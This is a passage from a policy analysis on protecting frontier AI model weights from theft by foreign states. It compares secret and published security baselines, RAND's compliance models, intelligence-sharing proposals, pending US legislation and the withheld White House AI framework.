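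This works only if the attacker can believe that the limit might be very high. A newspaper report that the leading labs can stop criminals but not states makes that harder to believe, so secrecy helps a lab that might be well protected more than one that everybody knows is not. Supporters of a published standard also reply that hackers, unlike this attacker, can keep trying and stop spending once something works.

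Secrecy would deter just as well if officials had made up the limit. Supporters of a secret baseline therefore still need the separate argument about what the agencies know to show that the limit would be a good one.

Classifying the administration's benchmark for AI models also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Even a model's own developers may not learn the details if they lack clearances, the article adds. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that firms face "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A security baseline would be harder to keep secret than the benchmark. Officials can test a model without telling its developer how, but a lab's engineers would have to read the baseline's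 description of the attacker, and any of them could leak it.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues have produced the most detailed study of how a mandate could operate. They examined how other US industries get firms to protect dangerous facilities or sensitive data. These industries included nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and defense contracting. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

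They found no single best design, but four elements mattered everywhere: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for failing them. Most of the evidence comes from programs that lacked one of these elements. Some electricity companies ignored their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalize companies. The number of federal investigators enforcing health privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. Defense contractors certified their own compliance until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

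The researchers also compared fixed lists of controls with requirements to achieve an outcome. Outcome requirements suit a wider range of sites, but they leave an auditor to judge how much security is enough. A design basis threat would give the auditor something to judge against.

From these lessons they sketched three compliance programs and a looser fourth option:

| Model | Who sets the rules | Who is covered | Main penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
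|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | All developers, with the strictest rules for the riskiest models | Fines and suspension | High | High | High |
| SecureAI | The federal office that approves cloud services | Labs whose models federal agencies use | Loss of federal approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | An industry consortium | Labs that join | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
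| Self-regulation with government help | Each lab, with shared technical standards | Labs that choose to take part | None | Low | Low | Low |

SAFE-AI comes closest to what supporters of a binding baseline want. Its top tier would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models would have to meet outcome standards, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo inspections and government penetration tests, in which authorized hackers try to break in. Fines would start at $100,000 for moderate violations and $10 million for critical ones, plus daily penalties until the lab fixed the problem. The regulator could also halt training.

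SecureAI would apply only to labs that want federal business, and outside assessors would test them before approval. FASSO would be voluntary to join but binding on members, with outside audits and a public list of certified models. The fourth option would give labs threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and government teams to test their defenses. It would also fill gaps in technical standards. The researchers compared 126 measures for protecting weights with existing standards and found several that no formal standard covered, so even a mandatory program could not rely on existing standards alone.

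The ratings in the table are judgments. The researchers had too little public data on security performance to say which existing program protects best, and they interviewed relatively few current lab employees. Their rating of SAFE-AI as setting the highest security bar is also a little odd, because its outcome standards aim at roughly RAND's levels 3 and 4, while SecureAI would require the equivalent of level 5 for models handling Secret and Top Secret data. SAFE-AI's clearer advantage is that labs could not opt out.

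None of the four models includes a classified description of the attacker. SAFE-AI's requirements would come from a rulemaking process with industry feedback, and the researchers think firms comply more readily when they help shape the rules. SAFE-AI's penetration tests could still draw on some classified intelligence. The NSA could supply the testers, and some government teams use such intelligence to imitate Russian or Chinese hackers without exposing its source. A lab could then test its defenses against a realistic imitation of the attacker without seeing the intelligence itself.

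### What Congress and others have proposed

No public proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to call specifically for a classified design basis threat for AI labs. Anne Neuberger wants the government to require more of the labs, but she did not call for a secret standard in her remarks to the *Financial Times*. Even Arnold would classify the models and methods, which is different from classifying a description of who might steal them.

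The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would have the Commerce Department set binding minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The department would write these rules through public notice and comment, and outside auditors would check compliance every year. The bill's framework requirements don't specify which attacker developers must defend against.

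The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the NSA to write a security "playbook" on threats to advanced AI, but the playbook would be guidance that labs would not have to follow. The House text defines the threat as nation-states and other highly resourced actors, according to congress.wiki. The playbook would also describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment, with security clearances and counterintelligence measures, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. Senator Mark Kelly, supporting the Senate version, said of the country's AI, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable," PYMNTS reported. Developers would get an unclassified edition, but small companies and independent researchers might be shut out of the classified guidance, according to congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness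 Act of 2025* (2025). ClearanceJobs reported that the Intelligence Authorization Act included a mandate for a similar playbook.

Some of the researchers behind RAND's security levels want the government to do more of the work itself. In a proposal published by the think tank IFP, they call for a national program to reach level 5 through better hardware, software, facilities and staff vetting. The program would make strong protection available to labs without requiring them to adopt it.

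Mandates have been hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, through June 2026, the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Congress could get close to a classified baseline by combining the two federal bills and requiring labs to be able to defeat the attackers described in the NSA's classified guidance, a connection that neither bill makes.

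## The case for sharing intelligence and keeping standards voluntary

A lab may be badly protected because it doesn't know about a threat, or because it knows but doesn't want to pay to stop it. Supporters of a mandate worry mostly that labs won't pay. People who favor voluntary sharing think labs already want to keep foreign spies out, so the government would achieve more by telling them what it knows and helping them act on it. Some senior government officials share this view. In October 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

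### Why a warning might do more than an order

The simplest argument for sharing intelligence is speed. If the NSA learned on Monday that a foreign unit was exploiting a flaw in a certain type of server, a lab with a cleared contact could take those servers offline by Tuesday. Rules take much longer: after September 11, the NRC needed 19 months to issue its new design basis threat, and plants had another 18 months to put their security plans into effect. But a government can both share intelligence and set rules. The NRC sends plants advisories between revisions, and a description of an attacker's budget and skills doesn't have to change every time the attacker finds a new flaw.

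Supporters also argue that labs understand their own systems better than officials do. The NSA has decades of experience guarding networks that few people can enter, whereas a lab keeps its weights on servers that handle queries from millions of strangers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers securing weights in that setting a difficult technical problem that could take years to solve against state attackers. An official who told labs exactly which controls to use could easily choose the wrong ones. That is a good reason not to write a checklist, but a design basis threat also lets the lab choose its own measures.

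A bigger problem with a mandate is that fear of enforcement can delay reports of intrusions. An engineer who finds that an intruder has used an administrator's account can call the NSA the same day or call the company's lawyers first. If a report might lead to a fine or an order to stop training, the lawyers will probably want to wait.

Labs have a recent reason to be careful. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its safeguarded version. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the government had acted over a narrow way around the safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Rebecca Hersman thinks the episode left trust between the two sides low (*Before the Next Mythos Moment*, 2026). Hersman is a researcher at GovAI who used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency,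 which works against weapons of mass destruction.

A legal duty to report breaches would overcome some of this reluctance, but it would work best for clear incidents, and agencies also want to hear early about things that merely look odd. A lab might notice a customer asking its model about an obscure laboratory technique, while an intelligence agency knows that a foreign weapons program is trying to master it. Neither would see the significance alone. This is the strongest part of the case for voluntary sharing, because the government can't easily compel a lab's staff to report a hunch, even if it can order the lab to adopt security measures.

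### Using the channels that already exist

CSET wants agencies to start sharing now because comprehensive regulation could be years away. It accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on. But agencies also know a lot about running secure facilities, and most of that knowledge doesn't come from spying. An agency could explain how it stops a single administrator from copying a secret database without revealing anything about a foreign hacking unit.

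It suggests three channels. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA runs with industry, has already held exercises on AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could pass information between its members and give agencies a single point of contact. More ambitiously, the industry could set up an information sharing and analysis center like those companies in other industries use to pool threat reports. The first channel looks less promising now, since CISA had no visible part in the White House's AI task force when Geller wrote about it in October.

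Agencies can also publish warnings. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published one describing Chinese distillation of US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A startup with no cleared staff could read it as soon as OpenAI could.

Some closer cooperation predates the 2026 orders. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. This suggests that a lab and a security agency can work together on very sensitive subjects without a mandate, though it is easier for the government to examine a model than to tell a company about the people trying to steal it.

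Besides sharing intelligence, CSET wants Congress to consider requiring companies to publish how they manage risks if they won't do so voluntarily, and to protect employees who report broken commitments. Because CSET does not offer sharing as a replacement for regulation, its argument is good support for sharing intelligence but much weaker support for relying on sharing alone.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

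Hersman thinks existing channels lack the necessary legal powers, classified computers and staff with high-level security clearances. She proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company experts would combine classified intelligence with what labs see in their own systems.

The center would handle the daily exchange of classified and company-sensitive data, write risk assessments, and test frontier models using classified information. Labs would have a regular place to report suspicious behavior. The center would also judge whether releasing certain scientific data could help someone build a weapon, and send out warnings in a crisis.

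The center Hersman proposes would be modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, with a small core of cleared experts from government and industry. She wants it to combine the NSA's technical skills with the CIA's analysts. Companies and agencies would share the costs and lend staff on rotation. She also mentions a proposed reserve corps of vetted AI experts whom the government could call up. Government and industry would both have a say in running the center, though she doesn't specify which agency would house it. Because she expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, others would get one-time briefings or less classified versions of reports.

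She proposes several safeguards to make companies willing to take part:

- Agencies could not use shared threat data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement.
- Companies that shared information in good faith would have some protection from liability.
- Companies would hand over suspicious prompts, findings about their models' abilities and signs of foreign targeting, but no identifiable user logs or proprietary information.
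- The center would not collect foreign intelligence or do police work at home.
- It would pool anonymized data itself, so that competitors would be less likely to break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

Export controls would be harder to deal with. A lab that sends someone a controlled finding about weapons can face civil or criminal penalties, so saying nothing is often safer. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the law.

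Her center would only partly address the theft of model weights. She wants it to start with biological risks, where the main worry is what people might do with a model, and she thinks the existing bodies for cyber threats are better developed. Labs could still learn about foreign spies there, but a center that starts with biology isn't an obvious place to brief them on a hacking unit. NSPM-11's offer of partnerships to "willing" companies fits that purpose better, and she suggests including the center in that effort.

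The protection from punishment also weakens enforcement. Suppose a lab tells the center that it has left weights on an exposed server, then does nothing about it for a year. The agency that knew about the problem could not use the report to make the lab fix it.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has already written some voluntary help into law. Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the NSA director to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. The guidance must cover weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect and recover from attacks. The NSA may work with companies voluntarily and lend them computing power. The guidance may be classified or unclassified. The section sets no deadline for it and does not require labs to follow it.

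According to ExecutiveGov (2025), the AI security playbook proposed in the House bill would have identified the levels of security at which the government needs to be involved in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. Section 6601 doesn't require the NSA to identify those levels.

Both intelligence committees have since approved bills for 2027 that would expand the work of the NSA's AI Security Center.

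| Measure | Provision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence act for 2026 | Section 6601 | Requires NSA guidance against theft by states | Law (Public Law 119-60) |
| Senate bill for 2027, S. 4615 | Section 701 | Starts a three-year program to share intelligence with AI companies | Committee approved it in May 2026 and issued its report on 5 August |
| Senate bill for 2027, S. 4615 | Section 704 | Opens a test facility to researchers and offers labs voluntary security advice | Same |
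| House bill for 2027, H.R. 9624 | AI Security Center provisions | Codify and expand the center's role | Committee approved it on 20 July 2026 |

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. The NSA could share intelligence with one company at a time or with several together, and would have to edit reports or lower their classification so that companies could use them. The sharing program could not set "standards, requirements, or best practices governing artificial intelligence development or deployment". Advice would have to come through other provisions, such as section 704, which would let company and academic researchers test unreleased models in an NSA facility with the developers' consent. The NSA would use that testing to give developers voluntary security guidance.

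Only companies that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could join the program. A lab that chose not to supply them would get no warnings, although a thief would want its weights just as much. The NSA could also consider a company's existing security when choosing participants. That would protect the intelligence but could exclude the labs that most need help.

The bill would preserve companies' trade secrets, and the information they provide would be exempt from public records requests. The bill has no equivalent of Hersman's rule against punishment, so a company would still have to consider what a regulator might do with a frank report.

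In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to develop a joint strategy for briefing a wider group of AI developers, infrastructure companies and outside researchers. It also favored faster clearances or one-time briefings for leading AI companies because it had "repeatedly heard" that the government was not engaging them enough on foreign spying. The bill's text does not include these instructions, and companies would give any information in return voluntarily.

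The Senate Intelligence Committee passed its 2027 intelligence bill 14 to 3 (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee (2026) also promised stronger requirements for sharing information on AI threats, and approved its bill by voice vote (BillTrack50, 2026). Congress often folds the annual intelligence bill into the defense bill at the end of the year (CyberScoop, *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*). Neither 2027 intelligence bill appears to have become law by early December.

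### When a lab says no

Under any of these proposals, a lab could ignore a warning or decline to take part. Outsiders might not know which labs had joined, as with the model-testing program that DiMolfetta described. One absent lab could matter a great deal, because a thief needs to copy only one frontier model.

The invented figures from the case for a mandate show how much information alone can achieve. A theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and better security would cost the lab $500 million. Better security saves the lab money only if it cuts the chance of a theft by more than 25 percentage points. Counting the losses to everyone else as well, it is worth the cost if it cuts that chance by more than about 2.3 points.

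A warning could persuade a lab to expect a cut of 30 points instead of 10, and the lab would then buy the program. But if the true figure is 10, even a perfectly informed lab has no financial reason to act, because sharing intelligence corrects its mistakes about the threat but doesn't make it take other people's losses into account.

Supporters of voluntary standards reply that a lab faces other pressures. For example, agencies can put security requirements in their contracts. This works well on a lab that wants government business, but one that earns most of its money elsewhere can turn down the contracts.

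Liability could give labs a stronger incentive to follow voluntary standards. CSET notes that agreed best practices can help clarify what counts as "reasonable care", so a lab that ignored them would have more trouble defending itself in court. If the lab in the example expected to pay $8 billion of other people's losses, its stake would rise to $10 billion and the program would be worth buying at 5 points. But victims might struggle to prove that a stolen model caused their injuries, especially if the thief was a foreign government. A broad liability shield of the kind that encourages sharing would weaken the incentive further. A narrower shield could protect sharing while leaving the lab responsible for poor security.

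Insurers could charge careless labs more or refuse to cover them. But they would mainly care about losses they might have to pay, and many limit their cover for attacks by states. Section 701 would also prevent a company from showing its insurer the intelligence it received unless the NSA agreed, so the insurer might set a price without knowing about the most serious threat.

The NSA may also have ways to press labs without a formal rule. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the agency's recent effort as "like a secret regulatory regime" in some ways. Such pressure might get results, but labs that feared the agency would have less reason to be candid with it. They would also lack the written requirements and formal procedures that a regulator has to provide.

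### How to tell whether sharing is enough

Voluntary sharing would be better judged by how long labs take to fix a problem after a warning, and by whether they accept measures that slow down their research, such as giving fewer employees access to the weights, than by the number of briefings, since a lab can attend every one and change nothing. The best evidence would come from skilled testers who imitated a state's hackers. If they got into most labs before the program and almost none two years later, that would be strong evidence that voluntary sharing works, provided the tests covered every lab near the frontier, including those that had declined to join.

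Comparing participants with other labs could mislead, because careful labs are more likely to sign up. It would be fairer to compare labs that all wanted to join but received their clearances at different times because of a backlog. An absence of known thefts would prove little, since competent spies try to leave no trace. A theft that followed an ignored warning would be strong evidence against relying on advice.

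Section 701 would require the NSA to report on how well its program worked and how many companies took part. But the NSA would be judging its own program, and the bill doesn't say how to measure success or require any tests of the labs' defenses. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the agency used all the time allowed, the report would not be due until about March 2030.

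## The case for a published standard

People outside the labs could not find out which attackers the labs were ready for, whether the government bound labs to a secret baseline or only briefed the willing ones. Supporters of a published standard object to this secrecy because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. They believe the public should be able to read the rules a private firm has to follow if the firm's failure could endanger them.

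Publishing the standard would also let researchers point out outdated requirements and let startups begin to comply before the government knows they exist. Courts could compare what a lab did with what the standard required, and insurers could set premiums based on the difference. The financial pressures that advocates of voluntary standards rely on would therefore work better if the standard were public.

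In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation draws a comparison with banks, arguing that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation and that depositors need to know their bank meets strong standards. US regulators publish the rules on how much capital a bank must hold but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the government would publish the standard but not a list of each lab's weaknesses.

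### The framework that the White House kept private

The main dispute over secret AI rules in 2026 has been about the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. The framework covers the government's review of models before their release, not how labs must protect their weights. It is still the best recent example of how officials treat rules for AI labs when nobody forces them to publish those rules.

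The administration finished the framework by its internal deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, sent representatives to the White House to go through the framework. 高 (2026) adds in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that attendees were still discussing whether to hold another meeting, so the text may not have been quite final.

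*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. This matters less for open-source developers, because the framework would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A small company with a closed model has a stronger complaint, because the government could ask to review its model under rules that only its largest competitors had read.

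Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy collected in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define "closed-source" or "advanced". During the 30-day review, the company would restrict its own employees' access to the model, which would sit in a high-security environment that logged every use. This comes close to a security requirement, but it would last only a month and apply only to models under review.

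### The argument over publishing it

The administration classified its benchmark for security reasons, but the framework is unclassified. When Axios asked about the framework, a White House official said that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The reply expresses a preference but gives no reason for it.

One possible defense of a classified baseline is that the framework is voluntary, so no company has to obey a rule it cannot read. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House decided that a model was a national security risk. Her view is consistent with what happened in June, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the order that took its two models offline.

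Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on 3 August, mainly about the commercial effects. They argued that customers who can't predict when the government will cut off a model will avoid relying on American models and may choose Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. The senators asked for an unclassified account of the government's standards, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a public framework in law.

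On 9 September, 28 organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but said the government had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needed to see it before legislating on the same subject.

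Protect Democracy had sued four federal bodies eight days earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It asked for the records by 30 September. Before the suit, only one of the four had addressed the substance of its request, saying that limited resources would delay an answer beyond 20 days. No ruling appears to be public.

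The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no official version appears to have come out by early December. The White House announced a separate agreement on 30 September, in which six companies committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

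Officials kept an unclassified document from the public while letting the largest companies read it. They could easily do the same with a security baseline that they had better reasons to hide. None of this proves that a secret baseline would be badly written.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, is the most developed public alternative. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with bipartisan support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

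The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements through notice and comment. Anyone could comment on the draft, and the Under Secretary would have to answer significant comments before the rule became final. A company that the White House left out in August could take part on the same terms as OpenAI. The Under Secretary would review the requirements at least once a year.

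A large developer that made a significant change to its published framework would have 30 days to justify it publicly. It would also have to publish a redacted version of its annual audit. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A startup that had spent $900 million would not have to publish a framework, even if its weights were valuable enough to steal. It would still have to report a theft, because according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents, including unauthorized access to model weights. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports. The summary includes no requirement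 to tell the public, so the public might never hear of a theft.

The bill would also let developers redact the reports they publish on new models to protect cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, so the public would see the whole rule but only part of each lab's response to it. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed outside organization that could read everything unredacted.

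A published rule can also be weak. If the Under Secretary asked labs only to describe their cybersecurity, a lab could comply by submitting two pages about encryption and access logs. The Under Secretary could avoid this by naming an attacker, for example by requiring that weights be safe from the attackers in RAND's level 4. A published standard can therefore include a design basis threat, as long as officials are willing to let attackers read it.

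The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It went to committee in July, and the committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. At the end of September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

### A secret test with public criteria

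A smaller change would open parts of the existing system to outside review. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard for covered frontier models and to decide which models meet it. Under that arrangement, nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. Liu would keep the benchmark classified and leave the final decision to the agencies, but have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers.

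Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access to new models. A hospital network or power company could then see what it had to do to qualify.

The research centers would be more independent of the labs than of the government, since the Pentagon pays for much of their work. They might be good at finding technical errors in a benchmark but less willing to say that an agency had classified too much. Publishing the criteria for partners would avoid this problem and reveal little to a foreign spy.

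### Whether secrecy would deter a rich attacker

In the invented example where a secret limit deters the attacker, the attacker valued success at $100 million and thought the limit could be anywhere from $10 million to $150 million. The attacker would lose money on average, whatever amount it spent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker values success at $100 million. If the attacker valued it at $300 million and everything else stayed the same, each extra $1 million spent would still raise the chance of success by 1 in 140, but that increase would be worth about $2.1 million.

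| Attacker spends | Chance of success | Average value of success | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | $0 | Loses $10 million |
| $45 million | 25% | $75 million | Gains $30 million |
| $80 million | 50% | $150 million | Gains $70 million |
| $115 million | 75% | $225 million | Gains $110 million |
| $150 million | 100% | $300 million | Gains $150 million |

This attacker does best by spending $150 million to be sure of success. Secrecy has made the attack much more expensive but hasn't prevented it. An attacker who knew that the real limit was $20 million would have spent only slightly more than that. In this example, secrecy deters only attackers who value success at less than $150 million, the highest limit they think possible. RAND's level 5 describes states that might spend up to $1 billion on one operation. To deter them, a lab would have to convince them that its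 defenses might withstand even more.

The calculation also assumes that attackers choose a budget in advance and lose all of it if they fail. That is roughly true of an armed raid on a reactor, but hackers can spend a little, see how far they get, and continue. If the tools and access from one attempt carry over to the next, they need to spend only the site's actual limit, which averages $80 million in the example. Even the attacker who values success at $100 million now comes out $20 million ahead on average, and so has a reason to attack.

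Good monitoring makes probing risky for an attacker, whether or not the lab's standard is secret. A lab that notices an attempt can close that route, and the attacker loses the money spent on it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule against relying on a secret design. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key should need to stay secret. The US government's standard encryption method, AES, follows this principle. It came out of an open international competition, its design is public, and the NSA allows agencies to protect Top Secret files with it.

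One reason for the principle is that some secrets are much easier to replace than others. A lab can change a key in minutes, but if a description of the attacker leaked, the lab might need a year or more to strengthen everything it had built around that description. A baseline that protects the weights only while it stays secret is therefore fragile.

Kerckhoffs's principle has limits outside cryptography, however. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still has no practical way to break it. A data center has a far smaller margin of safety. Its guards can stop only so many people, and its staff can be bribed for some amount of money, which an attacker would benefit from knowing. The principle is a good reason to build defenses that would survive publication, but it doesn't show that publishing every figure is harmless.

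### Publishing the controls and hiding the evidence

The government could use intelligence to choose security controls, publish the controls, and keep the intelligence secret. It did something similar in 1977 with the encryption standard DES, which IBM had designed with some help from the NSA. Anyone could read the tables that DES used to scramble data, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen them, and some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

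Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, later confirmed that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept it secret. Users had the protection for more than a decade without knowing what it was for. Because the rest of the design was public, critics could also find its real weakness. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that the keys were too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days.

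Supporters of a classified baseline reply that most controls are much easier to interpret than a table of numbers. If the government ordered every lab to replace one model of network switch within 30 days, a foreign unit that had been breaking in through that switch would know that somebody had noticed. Officials could hide the order among twenty others, which would make labs pay for measures they didn't need, or delay it for six months, which would leave the labs exposed in the meantime.

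A broader control reveals less about the intelligence behind it. A public standard could require labs to check that every device runs only the software its maker supplied, which would be sensible even if no spy had ever tampered with a switch. The check might also catch tampering that the agencies don't know about. But the agencies would still have to warn a lab privately if a particular switch needed to be disconnected immediately.

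## What intelligence agencies can tell labs without losing sources

Even a private warning to disconnect a switch can expose the source behind it, though nobody at the lab reveals the warning. If only six people in the foreign unit knew that the switch offered a way in, the unit has a short list of suspects as soon as the lab disconnects it.

An agency's warning to a lab might come from an agent inside the foreign service, an intercepted message, or the agency's own access to the adversary's network. An exposed agent may go to prison or die. An adversary who learns of an intercept will change codes, and one who finds an intruder in its network can quickly shut off access that took years to build. In 1927 the British government read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets switched to a practically unbreakable cipher, and British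 codebreakers could no longer read Soviet diplomatic messages.

Agencies also have a self-interested reason to withhold intelligence. An agency bears the loss of a source itself, while most of the harm from withholding a warning falls on the lab and the public. An agency that decides alone what to release will therefore tend to release too little, much as a lab underspends on security when others would bear the harm from a theft.

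### One warning in five versions

Suppose an agency learns from a sensitive source that a foreign intelligence service can compromise a component used in many AI data centers. The agency could give labs a full account, an order with no explanation, or something in between.

In a full classified briefing, the lab's cleared security chief would learn which component is at risk, which intelligence service is involved, roughly how the compromise works and how confident the analysts are. The briefing would almost certainly omit the agent's name. The lab could then search the right places for signs of an intruder, check other products for the same weakness, and decide whether to spend $40 million on replacements. But the engineers doing the work probably lack clearances, so the chief would have to tell them to remove thousands of parts without saying why.

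A one-time read-in gives an uncleared person access to one piece of intelligence after they sign a secrecy agreement. The lab's chief executive might spend an hour in a secure room and leave without notes. That could be enough to get the $40 million approved. But it would do little to help the engineers, and the executive would have no further access, even if the analysts later changed their minds.

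The NSA has briefed executives about a broadly similar threat. In 2012 its director, Keith Alexander, invited technology executives to a classified briefing near San Jose. In an email that Al Jazeera later published, he wrote that Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had just finished an 18-month effort to secure the software that starts business computers. In the invented case, too, the agency might do better to brief the component's maker, which could fix the product for every lab at once. That would require a trustworthy maker and a fixable problem.

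A tearline is a version of an intelligence report rewritten to hide its source. It might warn that a foreign actor may be able to alter a component and advise operators to compare the component's software with the manufacturer's copy. A lab's whole engineering team could act on that. But they wouldn't know how good the evidence was or whether anyone was targeting the lab in particular, so they would have more trouble justifying an expensive replacement.

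The agency could instead send technical indicators without context, such as the fingerprints of malicious files and the network addresses that the intruders use. The lab's monitoring software would flag any match. A match would be very useful, but the lack of one would mean little because intruders can change addresses. The engineers also wouldn't learn from the list that they should look at the component. Indicators can also expose a source, for example if a fingerprint belongs to a file that exists only on the foreign unit's own server.

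Finally, the government could order every lab to replace the component by 1 March without giving a reason. This would protect labs with no cleared staff, and they could start immediately. However, they wouldn't know whether a rival maker's version had the same problem, or that they should check whether an attacker had already got in through the old component.

Officials can sometimes support an order with facts that are already public. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software, citing the company's ties to Russian officials and the demands Russian law could place on it. The agencies could act on the order without knowing what the *New York Times* reported four weeks later, that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use the software to search for American secrets.

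### What the directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the rules for tearlines in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. A tearline has to agree with the original report and, when possible, carry a lower classification. Agencies must generally issue one with any report that contains threat information. If they haven't, another agency can ask for one and should normally get an answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The requester can suggest wording, but the agency that produced the report has to approve it. If that agency refuses, it must justify the refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

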